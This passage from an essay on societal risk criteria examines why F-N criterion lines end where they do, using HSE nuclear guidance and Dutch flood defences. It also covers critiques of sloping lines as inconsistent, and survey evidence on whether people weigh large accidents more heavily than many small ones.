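HSE shows how engineers calculate such figures. Suppose the main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut down the reactor fails once in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year for both failing. Nobody could confirm this by observation, because the roughly 35 power reactors Britain had in 1992 would need some 286,000 years to build up 10 million reactor-years. The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent. A single event that disabled both systems, which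 could be one that no one had thought of, would make the true frequency much higher.

HSE therefore warned readers not to take a figure such as 1 in a million literally, but to read it as a chance about a hundred times smaller than that of dying in a road accident within a year. HSE thought 1 failure in 10,000 demands was the best anyone could justifiably claim for software that shuts down a reactor. It also judged that human error not covered by the calculations might make a large release of radioactivity up to ten times as likely.

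If analysts cannot check small frequencies, a regulator has a good reason to stop the line. A limit of 1 in 100 billion a year would favour the analysts most willing to claim very low frequencies. This reason does not depend on how bad the larger accidents would be, and it explains the floors better than the ends of the Dutch and British lines, where it is only an inference.

Another problem with a floor is that someone has to decide which accidents lie below it. In 2002 Hong Kong's airport authority proposed an aviation fuel depot near a steel mill. Its assessors recognised that a tank might suddenly lose its entire contents, but judged this so unlikely that they left it out of the calculation. The mill's owner went to court, arguing that the assessment had to cover every hazardous scenario that might cause deaths. The owner lost in 2003 and 2005, but in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed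 the environmental permit. Under any criterion with a floor, an analyst who leaves out an accident because it is too rare is making a judgement that people nearby may want to contest.

### Dutch floods

The most natural explanation for the short axes is that few people live near any one plant. The Dutch line began with filling stations, where a fireball would kill people in the surrounding streets. If that is why it ends at 1,000 deaths, the endpoint has no meaning for hazards that can kill more, such as a flood in the Netherlands, which could kill thousands of people in a single night.

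Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues tested whether the criterion for plants could be applied to floods in a 2010 conference paper, *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, and a longer journal version, *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*. They estimated an F-N curve for every dike ring in the country. A dike ring is a flood-prone area with its own system of defences. Detailed studies existed for only three areas, so they used a simplified method.

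1. They took the yearly probability of a flood in each ring from a government study, which assumed that the defences met the legal standards.
2. They estimated the average number of deaths in a flood by multiplying the number of inhabitants, the share living in the part that would flood, the share who would not get out in time, and the share of those who would die. They set the last figure at 1% on the coast, where a storm surge gives little warning, and at 0.5% along the rivers.
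3. They assumed that the number of deaths varies around this average according to an exponential distribution.

In an invented ring with 400,000 inhabitants, where half live in the part that floods and a fifth of those escape, a mortality of 1% gives 1,600 deaths. The third step gives the curve:

P(N or more deaths in a year) = P(flood) × e^(−N/average deaths)

The researchers call this assumption coarse, but its results matched the three detailed curves well. Here are their inputs for three rings, with the last column calculated from the formula.

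| Dike ring | Probability of flood per year | Average deaths in a flood | 10,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1,566 | once in 6 million years |
| IJsselmonde | 1 in 4,000 | 1,341 | once in 7 million years |
| Dordrecht | 1 in 2,000 | 393 | less than once in 100 trillion years |

The last figure shows how much the tail depends on the assumed distribution. Dordrecht's average toll is about a quarter of South Holland's, but its calculated chance of 10,000 deaths is smaller by a factor of many millions, and no one has evidence for a difference that large. The estimates are more useful for tolls nearer the average, where the conflict with the criterion for plants is clear. In South Holland, a flood with 1,000 or more deaths has a chance of about 1 in 19,000 a year, some 53,000 times the limit for a chemical plant.

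The researchers therefore kept the criterion's exponent of 2, because Dutch policy for plants used it and they expected it to carry over, but they did not keep its C. For each ring, they found the line with that slope that just touched the ring's curve, and used the line's C as a score. IJsselmonde scored 150 and South Holland 103, compared with a C of 0.001 for a plant. Taken literally, a C of 150 would allow 150 fatal floods a year, so the scores are useful only for ranking the rings against each other. With an exponent of 1, the same eight rings came out worst, in a somewhat different order.

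They gave no cut-off figure for floods, and Hong Kong's would not work. IJsselmonde has a chance of about 1 in 8,400 a year of a flood with 1,000 or more deaths, and meeting Hong Kong's limit of 1 in a billion would require making such floods more than 100,000 times rarer. Stronger dikes might cut the probability tenfold. Extra dikes inside a ring could at best halve the deaths, and in some places would raise them because the water would rise faster. Better evacuation lowers the average toll but cannot remove the worst cases, because an evacuation can always fail. Planners also cannot prevent the risk by refusing a permit, as they can for a depot, because people in South Holland already live behind the dikes.

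With an exponent of 2, the area over which an analyst counts deaths also matters more. Suppose two rings each have a probability P of flooding and N people would die in each flood. If the rings never flood together, there are two chances of N deaths, and if they always do, there is one chance of 2N. Expected deaths are the same either way, but the exponent of 2 gives 2P × N² in the first case and P × (2N)², twice as much, in the second. The flood of 1953 broke through the defences in about 140 places, in roughly ten of today's dike rings. In the journal version, treating all the rings in each of five river and coastal systems as flooding together raised the national curve markedly at high death tolls. Anyone extending an averse line to very large accidents has to decide which deaths belong to the same accident.

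### A nuclear accident of 100 to 1,000 deaths

Nuclear accidents can also kill people far from the site, so the number of people living nearby does not limit the death toll. In 1992 scientists estimated that each millisievert of radiation, about half a year's natural dose in Britain, gives a person an extra 5 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer. If an accident exposed 2 million people to 10 millisieverts each, about 1,000 of them would die of cancer as a result, often decades later. About 500,000 of the 2 million would die of cancer anyway, so nobody could tell which deaths the accident had caused.

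HSE wrote its document because a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell had asked for guidelines on tolerable risk. To judge very large accidents, HSE would have liked to add up every possible accident, taking into account its probability and all its consequences. These would include deaths, adjusted for society's aversion to losing many lives at once, as well as abandoned land and political disruption. HSE concluded that there was no agreed way to value these consequences. The only alternative it saw was to choose one sizeable accident as a reference point and compare it with other disasters.

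HSE chose an accident that would cause 100 to 1,000 deaths, immediately or eventually. It used such a wide range because the toll would depend on the weather and because, as far as engineers could calculate, 100 deaths were about as likely as 1,000. Much larger accidents were substantially less likely. HSE said that one should then allow for these "much larger and exceedingly improbable events", but did not say how much allowance to make.

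For comparison, HSE's report used Canvey Island and the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE suggested that 1 in 1,000 a year might be the most society would tolerate for a major accident, that society tries to do better, and that it could reasonably demand a lower risk where it has a choice, as with nuclear power. The 1988 edition had gone further, calling one considerable accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of reactors just tolerable.

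In 1988 HSE thought that 20 modern reactors might be about ten times less likely than Canvey to cause an accident of comparable size, based on calculations that took little account of human error. In 1992, after including human error as far as it could, it put the risk from a programme of 20 to 50 reactors level with Canvey's. It declined to say how many reactors would be too many, because it did not know the risks of future designs and the government would decide on each station in turn. HSE did set a target of making one kind of "large release", much smaller than the one at Chernobyl, rarer than once in 10 million reactor-years if reasonably practicable.

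### Who decides about the largest accidents

HSE ended the document by saying that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a task for "Parliament and the public", not the regulator. This is the clearest documentary support for the idea that the largest accidents are a matter for politicians. The Dutch flood researchers describe a similar arrangement. A local council that breaks the rules on hazardous plants can lose in court, but nobody can successfully sue the central government if it misses its own flood standards for lack of money, because Parliament is responsible for both the standards and the budget. For chemical plants, it is only an inference that officials stopped the line so that ministers could take over.

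The passage closest to a moral limit is also in HSE's document. HSE thought that probably no benefit, however large, would make people willing to accept the consequences of a major nuclear accident if these were certain, unless the benefit was avoiding an even greater misfortune. But it immediately added that the comparison must take account of how probable the accident is. On that view, a sufficiently small chance of a very large accident can be worth taking, and the regulator has to weigh that chance against the benefits however many people the accident could kill.

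The lines therefore end where they do mostly because of the hazards regulators drew them for, and because engineers can establish little about very rare events. Hong Kong chose its cut-off deliberately, but as a rule about where plants and housing may be located. HSE gave the most thought to death tolls beyond the usual range, and for these it published a reference accident and an instruction to allow for worse ones.

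## Does a sloping line give consistent decisions?

Regulators who use a criterion line usually require the risk curve to lie below it at every death toll. In 1997 Evans and Verlander argued that this rule leads to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Their objection applies to neutral lines as well as steep ones, so a regulator cannot avoid it by dropping the extra weight on large accidents.

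### Judging a curve by its worst point

To apply the rule, an analyst can divide the height of the curve at each N by the limit there. Evans and Verlander call the largest of these ratios the intolerability of the hazard, v, and the hazard fails if v is above 1. For the invented plant with three accidents, measured against the neutral line with C = 0.01, the ratio is 0.24 at 2 deaths, 0.42 at 20 and 0.30 at 300. So v is 0.42 and the plant passes. The rest of the curve doesn't affect the result.

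Evans and Høj explain that choosing the option with the lowest v is a minimax rule in decision theory. Such a rule picks the option whose worst case is least bad and ignores the other cases. Here the worst case is the death toll at which the curve is highest relative to the line, which may not be the deadliest accident.

Suppose the plant's operator can afford one of two projects, and uses v to choose between them.

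| Project | Expected deaths per year afterwards | v afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.42 |
| Remove the explosion | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| Remove the fire and the gas release | 0.004 | 0.40 |

The rule favours removing the explosion, although the other project would prevent more deaths on average. A regulator who gave large accidents extra weight would have even more reason to prefer the other project, because it also removes the deadliest accident.

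### Two airlines swap aircraft

Evans and Verlander thought inconsistency a more serious fault than unreasonableness. They argued that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. Limits on expected deaths always meet this condition, because both the expected deaths and the limits can be added.

A sloping criterion line does not give consistent decisions. In one counterexample, one system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. The limit on the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths is 1/N for each system. Both just meet it, since 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. For the two systems together, the limit is 2/N. Accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. At 100 deaths the ratio is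 0.5. The largest ratio, v, is therefore 0.55 for the combined system, but consistency requires it to be 1.

This happens because the two systems reach their limits at different death tolls, while adding the limits doubles the allowance at both. At any toll, the combined ratio is the average of the two separate ratios, weighted by their limits. The combined v can therefore never exceed the larger of the two separate values, but it can be much lower. If both accidents were 1.5 times as frequent, each system would fail with a v of 1.5, but the two together would pass with 0.83.

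A defender of the line could reply that limits should not add up, and that a merged company should face the same line as any other. Under that rule, the merged system has a v of 1.1 against 1/N and fails, although both of its parts passed. Jongejan reports that Evans and Verlander also showed that the verdict could change without a merger, when risks move between two airlines. With the numbers from the counterexample, one airline could fly small aircraft and the other large ones, and they could then swap half their fleets.

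| Airline | Crashes with 10 deaths per year | Crashes with 100 deaths per year | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft only | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large aircraft only | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Either airline after the swap | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.55 |

The same aircraft make the same flights with the same chance of crashing, yet each airline has gone from the limit to just over half of it. Both could now fly 1.8 times as much and still pass, which would raise expected deaths from 2 to 3.6 a year.

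### The 7.5-fold difference

Høj found that with C = 0.01, a hazard whose curve touches the neutral line at every death toll up to 1,000 has expected deaths of 0.075 a year, compared with 0.01 for a hazard with a single accident size. The factor of 7.5 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000. Each tenfold extension of the line adds about 2.3 to this sum, without limit, so the factor depends on where the line stops.

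| Last death toll on the line | Largest ratio of expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 |

A steeper line does not remove the discrepancy. With α = 2, a regulator presumably wants to limit the average of the squared death toll, and this average is C for every hazard that has a single accident size and just meets the line. A hazard whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000 also just meets it, but has an average 13.3 times as high.

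Inspectors met the same difficulty when they turned Britain's 50-death point into a limit on expected deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a neutral line through the point and gave an upper boundary of 75,000 for potential loss of life. HSE gave no unit, but 75,000 deaths per million years is 0.075 a year, which equals Høj's sum. The lower boundary, for "broadly acceptable" risk, was 520. That matches the sum for a line a hundred times lower if the sum stops at 100 deaths instead of 1,000. If this reading is right, the boundaries are a factor of 144 apart instead of the intended 100 because the analysts stopped the two sums at different numbers of deaths.

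The limit on expected deaths can also contradict the line from which HSE derived it. If a plant's only possible accident would kill 50 people and is expected once in 1,000 years, the accident's frequency is five times what the 2001 point allows. But the plant would meet the limit on expected deaths, because it averages 0.05 a year and the limit is 0.075.

### Minimising expected disutility

Evans and Verlander proposed that regulators choose the option with the lowest expected disutility, where u(n) is the badness of an accident with n deaths:

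expected disutility = sum of f × u(n)

Every accident contributes to the total, so a project that removes a fire always gets credit for it. The total for the two airlines is also the same before and after the swap. If u(n) = n², the small aircraft contribute 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the large ones 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, whichever company flies them. The rule works with any u, including u(n) = n, so it does not determine whether a death in a large accident should count for more.

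HSE's risk integral already has this form, with u(n) = n^a. Jongejan cites Hirst's *A note on F-n curves, expected numbers of fatalities, and weighted indicators of risk* (1998) as an example of this common interpretation, which makes HSE's screening index an instance of the rule that Evans and Verlander recommended. An analyst can also calculate expected disutility directly from an F-N curve:

sum of f × u(n) = sum over N of F(N) × [u(N) − u(N−1)]

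The differences in badness from 1 to 20 deaths add up to u(20), so an accident with 20 deaths contributes its frequency times u(20). If u(n) = n, every difference is 1 and the sum is the expected number of deaths. If u(n) = n², the difference at N is 2N − 1, so the height of the curve at 300 deaths has 599 times the weight of its height at one death.

A criterion line does not allow the trade-offs that this sum allows. Jongejan considers a plant that kills 10 people once in 100 years and 100 people once in 10,000 years. If a regulator squares the number of deaths, the expected disutility is 0.01 × 100 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 2 a year. Suppose the regulator finds this just acceptable and the operator then eliminates the larger accident. The regulator should now accept the smaller one twice as often, at 0.02 a year, because the total is again 2. But a line drawn to fit the original curve allows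 accidents with 10 or more deaths only 0.0101 times a year. Jongejan shows that the same line would still be right only if 100 deaths were no worse than 10.

Jongejan also cites a caution from Bedford, a professor of risk analysis, about reading the integral as expected utility. The integral scores each accident separately, not the year's total deaths. If ten accidents with 10 deaths each happened in one year, an exponent of 2 would give 10 × 100 = 1,000, whereas squaring the year's 100 deaths would give 10,000. The two methods agree when accidents are so rare that two almost never happen in the same year, which is true of most chemical plants. Even then, the exponent expresses aversion to large accidents, whereas economists use "risk aversion" to mean a dislike of uncertainty about the total.

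Jongejan also doubts the assumption that a regulator's view of accidents with 10 deaths does not depend on how many smaller accidents happen. People who have just lived through several small fires may well judge a moderate one more harshly.

### How many plants may a country have?

Minimising expected disutility does not settle how many hazards a regulator should allow. A cap on each plant's disutility, like a criterion line, lets the national total grow as plants are added. Any limit per plant also gives operators a reason to redefine what counts as a plant. A complex that exceeds the Dutch line tenfold could split into ten companies, each with a tenth of the risk, and meet the line without any physical change to the site.

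Dutch rules once prevented this. Jongejan explains that the limit on individual risk also protected people at neighbouring establishments. If a complex had split into separate companies, the risk from one would almost certainly have exceeded the limit at the next, and one of them would have had to close. The government dropped this protection in the 2004 decree.

Judging transport risk per kilometre instead of over the whole route can reverse the ranking of two options. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On the first, every kilometre just meets the Dutch value. On the second, one kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the rest carry little risk. The authority would accept the first route and object to the second, although accidents on the second are up to five times rarer overall.

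Vrijling, a Delft professor of hydraulic engineering, and his colleagues tackled the problem from the other end in the 1990s. They set a limit for a whole activity across the country and then divided it among the installations. TU Delft gives the national limit as

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ β × 100

where E(N) is the average number of deaths a year, σ(N) is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the yearly toll varies around that average, and k is a constant that they set at 3. The policy factor β allows more risk for activities that people choose and benefit from. It is 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living near a factory. Vrijling and his colleagues based these values on accident statistics, on the assumption that existing risks reflect what society has come to accept.

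The standard deviation makes the limit averse to large accidents. An accident that kills one person with a probability of 1 in 100 a year and one that kills 100 people with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year both cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1.0, so with k = 3 the left-hand side is 0.31 for the small accident and 3.01 for the large one.

To get from the national limit to a line for each plant, assume that the country has M plants, each with the same small chance p a year of an accident that kills N people.

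1. If the accidents are independent, the national average is M × p × N, and the standard deviation is close to N × √(M × p).
2. For rare accidents the standard deviation is much larger than the average, so the average drops out. The limit becomes k × N × √(M × p) ≤ 100β.
3. Solving for p gives p ≤ C / N², where C = (100β / (k × √M))².

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and M = 1,000, C is 0.001, which reproduces the Dutch line for chemical plants. The exponent of 2 appears because the standard deviation grows in proportion to N but only with the square root of p, though officials may have chosen it for other reasons. The match depends on setting β to 0.03. TU Delft lists 0.01 for factories and filling stations, which would make C nine times smaller.

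The formula does answer the objection about numbers, because C halves for each plant when the number of plants doubles. With β = 0.03, the limit for all the plants together is one accident with 100 deaths in 10,000 years, whether there are 100 plants or 10,000.

This answer relies on the plants failing independently. If one cause could make all 1,000 fail at once, each would need a limit 1,000 times stricter. Such a cause is far-fetched for chemical plants, but the storm of 1953 flooded about ten of today's dike rings together. The national limit also fails Evans and Verlander's consistency test, because the standard deviations of independent risks do not add. Two equal groups of plants have a combined standard deviation 1.4 times that of either group, so if each group just met its limit, together they would reach only about 0.7 of the sum of the two limits. At high probabilities the formula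 gives perverse results. With k = 3, a 90% chance of N deaths scores 1.8N, while certain death for N people scores only N. No regulator would face that choice over a chemical plant, but it shows that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not a general measure of harm.

Someone must also decide how to divide the national limit. Jongejan objects to equal shares because reducing risk costs more in some places than in others, and in principle the limit should be looser where safety is expensive. Estimating those costs for every site would be too much work, so he suggests using the amount of hazardous material as a proxy. The analyst divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold in the Seveso directive, 200 tonnes for LPG and 25 for chlorine, and adds the results. In his invented road network, a route that carries 250,000 tonnes of LPG and 5,000 tonnes of chlorine a year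 scores 1,250 + 200 = 1,450, or 36% of the network's total. It therefore gets 36% of the national limit of 1.5/N², or 0.54/N². The quietest route gets about a tenth of that. Jongejan admits that the method lacks scientific rigour and offers it mainly to stimulate debate.

### The line as a screening test

The strength of these objections depends on how a regulator uses the line. If it were a hard limit, regulators would close or permit plants based on verdicts that change when companies reorganise. British and Dutch regulators mostly used it earlier, to decide which cases needed closer attention. HSE told its inspectors to look first at whether an operator followed good practice, and to demand deeper analysis the closer a site's risk came to the upper boundary. It did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, but asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily. In the Netherlands,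 TU Delft notes, authorities had to justify a group risk even when it lay below the line.

A screening test has to be quick, and a full F-N curve is slow to calculate. *QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004) describes a rough index that HSE used instead, which needed only the frequency and death toll of the worst accident. The index overestimated that frequency at sites where very many people could die, but HSE used it only to screen and rank sites, so its absolute value mattered little. The researchers wanted a more accurate method for decisions about specific safety measures. At a chlorine plant, they found that 5 scenarios, instead of the 51 in the full analysis, were enough to reproduce the part of the curve with the largest accidents.

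A line on a graph also lets councillors and residents see at which death toll a site is unusual, which they can't see from a single total. Jongejan doubts that anyone will establish a formal link between F-N criteria and expected utility theory, but still regards the criteria as practical tools for roughly balancing safety against other interests.

The minimax objection is much weaker against a line used in this way. Under ALARP an operator has to consider every accident, including those far below the line. In the invented plant, the operator compares the cost of a sprinkler in the loading bay with the deaths it would prevent, and the curve's height at 20 deaths does not matter. The inconsistency also matters less, because a second containment wall saves the same number of lives whichever company owns the tank.

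The inconsistency does not disappear, though, because the screening result affects how much an operator must spend. HSE let inspectors use its societal risk tools to judge how far costs could exceed benefits before they became grossly disproportionate, and mentioned a suggested upper value of 10 times. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death, a measure that would prevent 0.2 deaths over its lifetime has a benefit of £330,000. An operator whose site had a low societal risk might have to spend up to twice that, or £660,000, while one whose site was near the boundary might have to spend up to £3.3 million to prevent the same expected number of deaths. Guidelines can also come to be treated as firm limits as others adopt them. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, write that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 document to set the boundaries between its own risk regions.

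HSE moved partly towards Evans and Verlander's position. Citing research that questioned explicit aversion to scale, it told inspectors to base ALARP judgements on expected deaths, although its software still calculated the weighted integral. Expected deaths are the expected disutility when u(n) = n, so the judgements of inspectors who followed this advice no longer depended on the worst point of a curve.

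Neither ALARP nor the change of measure limits the number of plants. An operator who has taken every reasonable precaution at one site may build a second plant with the same precautions, doubling the national risk. Controlling the total requires a national limit such as Vrijling's, or a minister or planning authority willing to refuse a plant whose own risk is tolerable.

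## Do people judge one large accident worse than many small ones?

Any disutility function needs an exponent, whether the regulator builds it into a line or a weighted sum. The usual argument for an exponent above 1 is that the public wants large accidents to get extra weight. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, observed that many agencies had accepted this argument although nobody had shown that lay people wanted the extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, trace the argument to nuclear engineers in the 1970s, who noticed that people seemed to accept everyday hazards but worried about rare disasters, and inferred an aversion to catastrophe.

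That inference is weak, because a reactor accident differs from a car crash in much more than the number of victims. Drivers, for example, have some control over their risk and are familiar with it. To isolate the effect of the death toll, a researcher has to keep expected deaths equal and change only how many people die together. People with an exponent above 1 will prefer a hundred accidents with one death each to a single accident with a hundred deaths. People with an exponent below 1 will prefer the single large accident, an attitude that Rheinberger and Treich call catastrophe acceptance.

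Their review lists 19 results from surveys about life and death. Thirteen point to acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed.

### Many small accidents or one large one

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) drew on several surveys of this kind in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. In one, several hundred students chose between making accidents with one death rarer and making accidents with 300 deaths rarer. More than 70% chose the accidents with one death, although the other option would have prevented more expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich report that acting on the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

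In 1995, the British economists Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether a single London Underground accident with 25 to 30 deaths was worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Only 20% said it was, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When the question was instead how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents. The 20% and 23% are close, so the result doesn't seem to depend on whether people were judging how bad the accidents were or deciding what to do about them.

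Swiss officials have long weighted deaths with an exponent above 1, and a national strategy on natural hazards promoted the practice in 2005. Rheinberger and Bründl (2008), in *Standing in the Shoes of Hazard Managers*, tested whether lay people would do the same. They asked 450 people to imagine managing two roads exposed to avalanches, with only enough money to protect one. The roads differed in how often fatal avalanches occurred and how many people each avalanche killed. Across three such choices, the answers implied an average exponent below 1. People cared more about the chance that anyone would die than about the exact number of victims.

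A preference for preventing small accidents may come from ideas about responsibility. In follow-up questions to Rheinberger's experiments, participants said that a planner should answer for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. On that view, a planner is more to blame for five crashes at one junction than for one coach falling into a ravine.

### Measuring the exponent

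A choice between two options shows only which one someone prefers. To estimate the exponent, researchers have used a series of linked questions called the trade-off method. Here is an invented example.

1. Option A leads to either no deaths or 200 deaths, with equal chances. Option B leads to either 100 deaths or x deaths, also with equal chances. The respondent names the x that makes the two options equally bad.
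2. For that x, the badness of x deaths must equal the extra badness of going from 100 deaths to 200.
3. The researcher puts x in place of "no deaths" in option A, and the respondent names a new, larger figure for option B. The researcher repeats this step several times.

Each answer adds the same amount of badness as the one before, so the gaps between the answers show how badness grows with the death toll.

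| Respondent's exponent | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 76 | 172 | 279 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 173 | 245 | 300 |

The gaps widen if the exponent is below 1 and shrink if it is above 1. All the chances are even, so misjudging small probabilities cannot distort the result.

Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006), in *Risk Preferences Regarding Multiple Fatalities*, used this method with 87 people in Sweden who knew about risk and crisis management from their work or studies. The questions covered 0 to 1,000 deaths. Most respondents had an exponent below 1, so in their judgment each additional death made an accident worse by less than the one before. Rheinberger questioned lay people and hazard experts about accidents with 1 to 100 deaths, and neither group showed extra aversion to the larger ones.

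In a separate task on road accidents, with one to six deaths a year, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84. At that value, an accident that kills six people is about as bad as 4.5 accidents that kill one. The exponent is only modestly below the neutral value of 1, and a task with so few deaths gives no reason to expect the same exponent at 1,000 deaths. But a regulator who uses an exponent of 2 and claims to follow public opinion would count the accident with six deaths as 36 single deaths.

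### Where researchers have found aversion

The clearest finding of aversion comes from officials. Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, questioned 23 people in Lyon, including most of the area's decision-makers on industrial hazards. The officials named the probabilities at which accidents with 100 and with 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with 10 deaths. A neutral official would say 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, while an official with an exponent of 2 would say 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The Lyon officials were strongly averse, which the researchers took as support for giving large accidents extra weight.

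Itaoka and colleagues (2006) also found aversion to large accidents in a choice experiment on what people would pay to reduce the risk of death from fossil-fuel and nuclear power. The hypothetical nuclear accidents would kill 4,000 to 20,000 people. Respondents focused more on how many people would die in an accident than on how likely it was.

Officials sometimes differ less sharply from the public. In *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions as the general public?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012) asked both groups in Sweden to choose between safety projects as if they made public policy. The public most often chose to prevent many small accidents. About 40% of the administrators also chose this, another 40% chose to prevent one large accident, and the remaining 20% had no preference. The two groups' answers to the other questions, such as those about the ages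 of victims, showed only minor differences.

| Study | Who answered | Deaths in one accident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic and colleagues | several hundred students | 1 or 300 | most would prevent the small accidents |
| Hubert and colleagues | 23 decision-makers in Lyon | 10 to 1,000 | strong aversion |
| Jones-Lee and Loomes | 222 people asked about the Underground | 25 to 30 | most thought separate accidents worse |
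| Abrahamsson and Johansson | 87 people with knowledge of risk management | up to 1,000 | most had an exponent below 1 |
| Itaoka and colleagues | people asked about power generation | 4,000 to 20,000 | aversion |
| Rheinberger | lay people and hazard experts | 1 to 100 | no aversion in either group |
| Carlsson and colleagues | the public and administrators | up to 200 | public preferred preventing small accidents, administrators split |

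### Why the answers differ

The size of the accidents does not explain why the studies disagree. Hubert and colleagues found aversion over almost the same range of accident sizes in which Abrahamsson and Johansson found the opposite. Another study in Rheinberger and Treich's list points to acceptance at 5,000 to 20,000 deaths, close to the range that Itaoka and colleagues used.

Expertise does not explain it either, since the trained people in Sweden and Rheinberger's hazard experts were not averse. Holding office may matter more. The Lyon officials were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich suggest that they may have had the constraints of their jobs in mind. An official whose town loses 100 people in one night can expect an inquiry, which is unlikely after 100 separate road deaths. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a sample of 23, and the even split among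 the Swedish administrators fits it only loosely.

The method can also make people appear averse to large accidents. For *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, a master's thesis at Delft, Prevaes (2023) gave people a series of choices about floods and fitted curves to their answers. People became less sensitive to each further unit of loss as losses grew, whereas an exponent above 1 implies that they become more sensitive. They also gave small probabilities too much weight and hardly distinguished between those below 1 in 100. Someone who sees little difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 has to name a tiny probability before a large accident seems no worse than a small one. In Lyon, where officials answered in probabilities, an analyst would have read such an answer as a high exponent.

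Prevaes recalculated the Dutch flood standards using these preferences. The optimal flood probabilities fell roughly tenfold, mostly because people overweight small probabilities. Public attitudes may therefore support stricter standards for rare disasters without supporting an exponent that gives extra weight to larger death tolls. People who overweight a 1 in 10,000 chance do so equally whether 10 or 10,000 people would die.

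Wording can reverse the result. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme 400 people would certainly die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Expected deaths are 400 in both cases, so a regulator with any exponent above 1 should choose the certain 400. When Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes as deaths, 78% of respondents chose the gamble, but when they described them as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. In 2001 Druckman gave respondents both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain result. No function of the number of deaths can reproduce these answers, because the numbers were the same each time.

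Some of the results in the review also have little to do with large accidents. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to half of the islanders would leave that half with a 5% chance and the others with 15%. All but one respondent chose equal doses. The review counts this as acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death toll more widely, but the variance only rises from 8.75 to 9. The respondents almost always chose the option they called fairer, so their answers probably show a dislike of leaving fifty people without serum. The same doubt applies to one of the three findings of aversion. Hammerton and colleagues asked in 1982 whether one person should die for certain or 100 people should each run a 1 in 100 risk, and 100 out of 118 respondents approved of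 the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 out of 53 preferred the shared risk.

People's concern about the kind of accident can also look like concern about its size. Jones-Lee and Loomes are usually cited for finding that people would pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the Underground than one on the roads, but their respondents did not think that many deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. HSE later funded research on this question. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reported two new studies and a literature review.

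In one study, researchers asked 78 people in focus groups which of two causes of death they would rather see become slightly more likely for themselves. They asked first without naming the causes and then with the names, to separate dread from the size of the risk. Participants clearly dreaded train accidents and fires in public places, which can kill many people at once. But they also knew that such deaths were unlikely, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers recommended the same value for preventing any of these deaths, £1.38 million at 2004 prices.

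The other study asked people to set priorities as citizens. Its scenarios varied the number of deaths prevented (10, 15, 25 or 50), the victims' ages, how long they suffered and who was to blame. In the unadjusted results, respondents gave rail deaths clear priority over car deaths. But the drivers were to blame for their own deaths in the scenarios, and after the researchers adjusted for this, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a car death. The researchers named age, blame and suffering as the key factors. This is only indirect evidence about accident size, because a programme that saves 50 lives may save them one at a time. It does show that blame could lead the public to demand safer trains even if people did not care how many died together. Spackman, who wrote the review for HSE, thought the scale of an accident might still matter more to people as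 citizens than as passengers thinking of their own safety.

All these questions are hypothetical, and few respondents have ever had to plan for a whole population. Experiments with real stakes have to use money. In one that Rheinberger and Treich describe, people would pay more for insurance against losses that struck individuals separately than against losses that struck everyone together, which again suggests no special fear of a shared disaster. But losing money along with others is a poor model of a town losing its inhabitants, and Rheinberger and Treich do not treat the result as direct evidence.

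### The largest death tolls

Most of the questions in the review involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. Fischhoff's 1983 questions went up to 100,000, and in every version at least 70% of respondents preferred a gamble to a certain loss. The largest toll is 200 million, about one in forty people alive today, in a ranking task by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007). Rheinberger and Treich classify the result of that task as acceptance.

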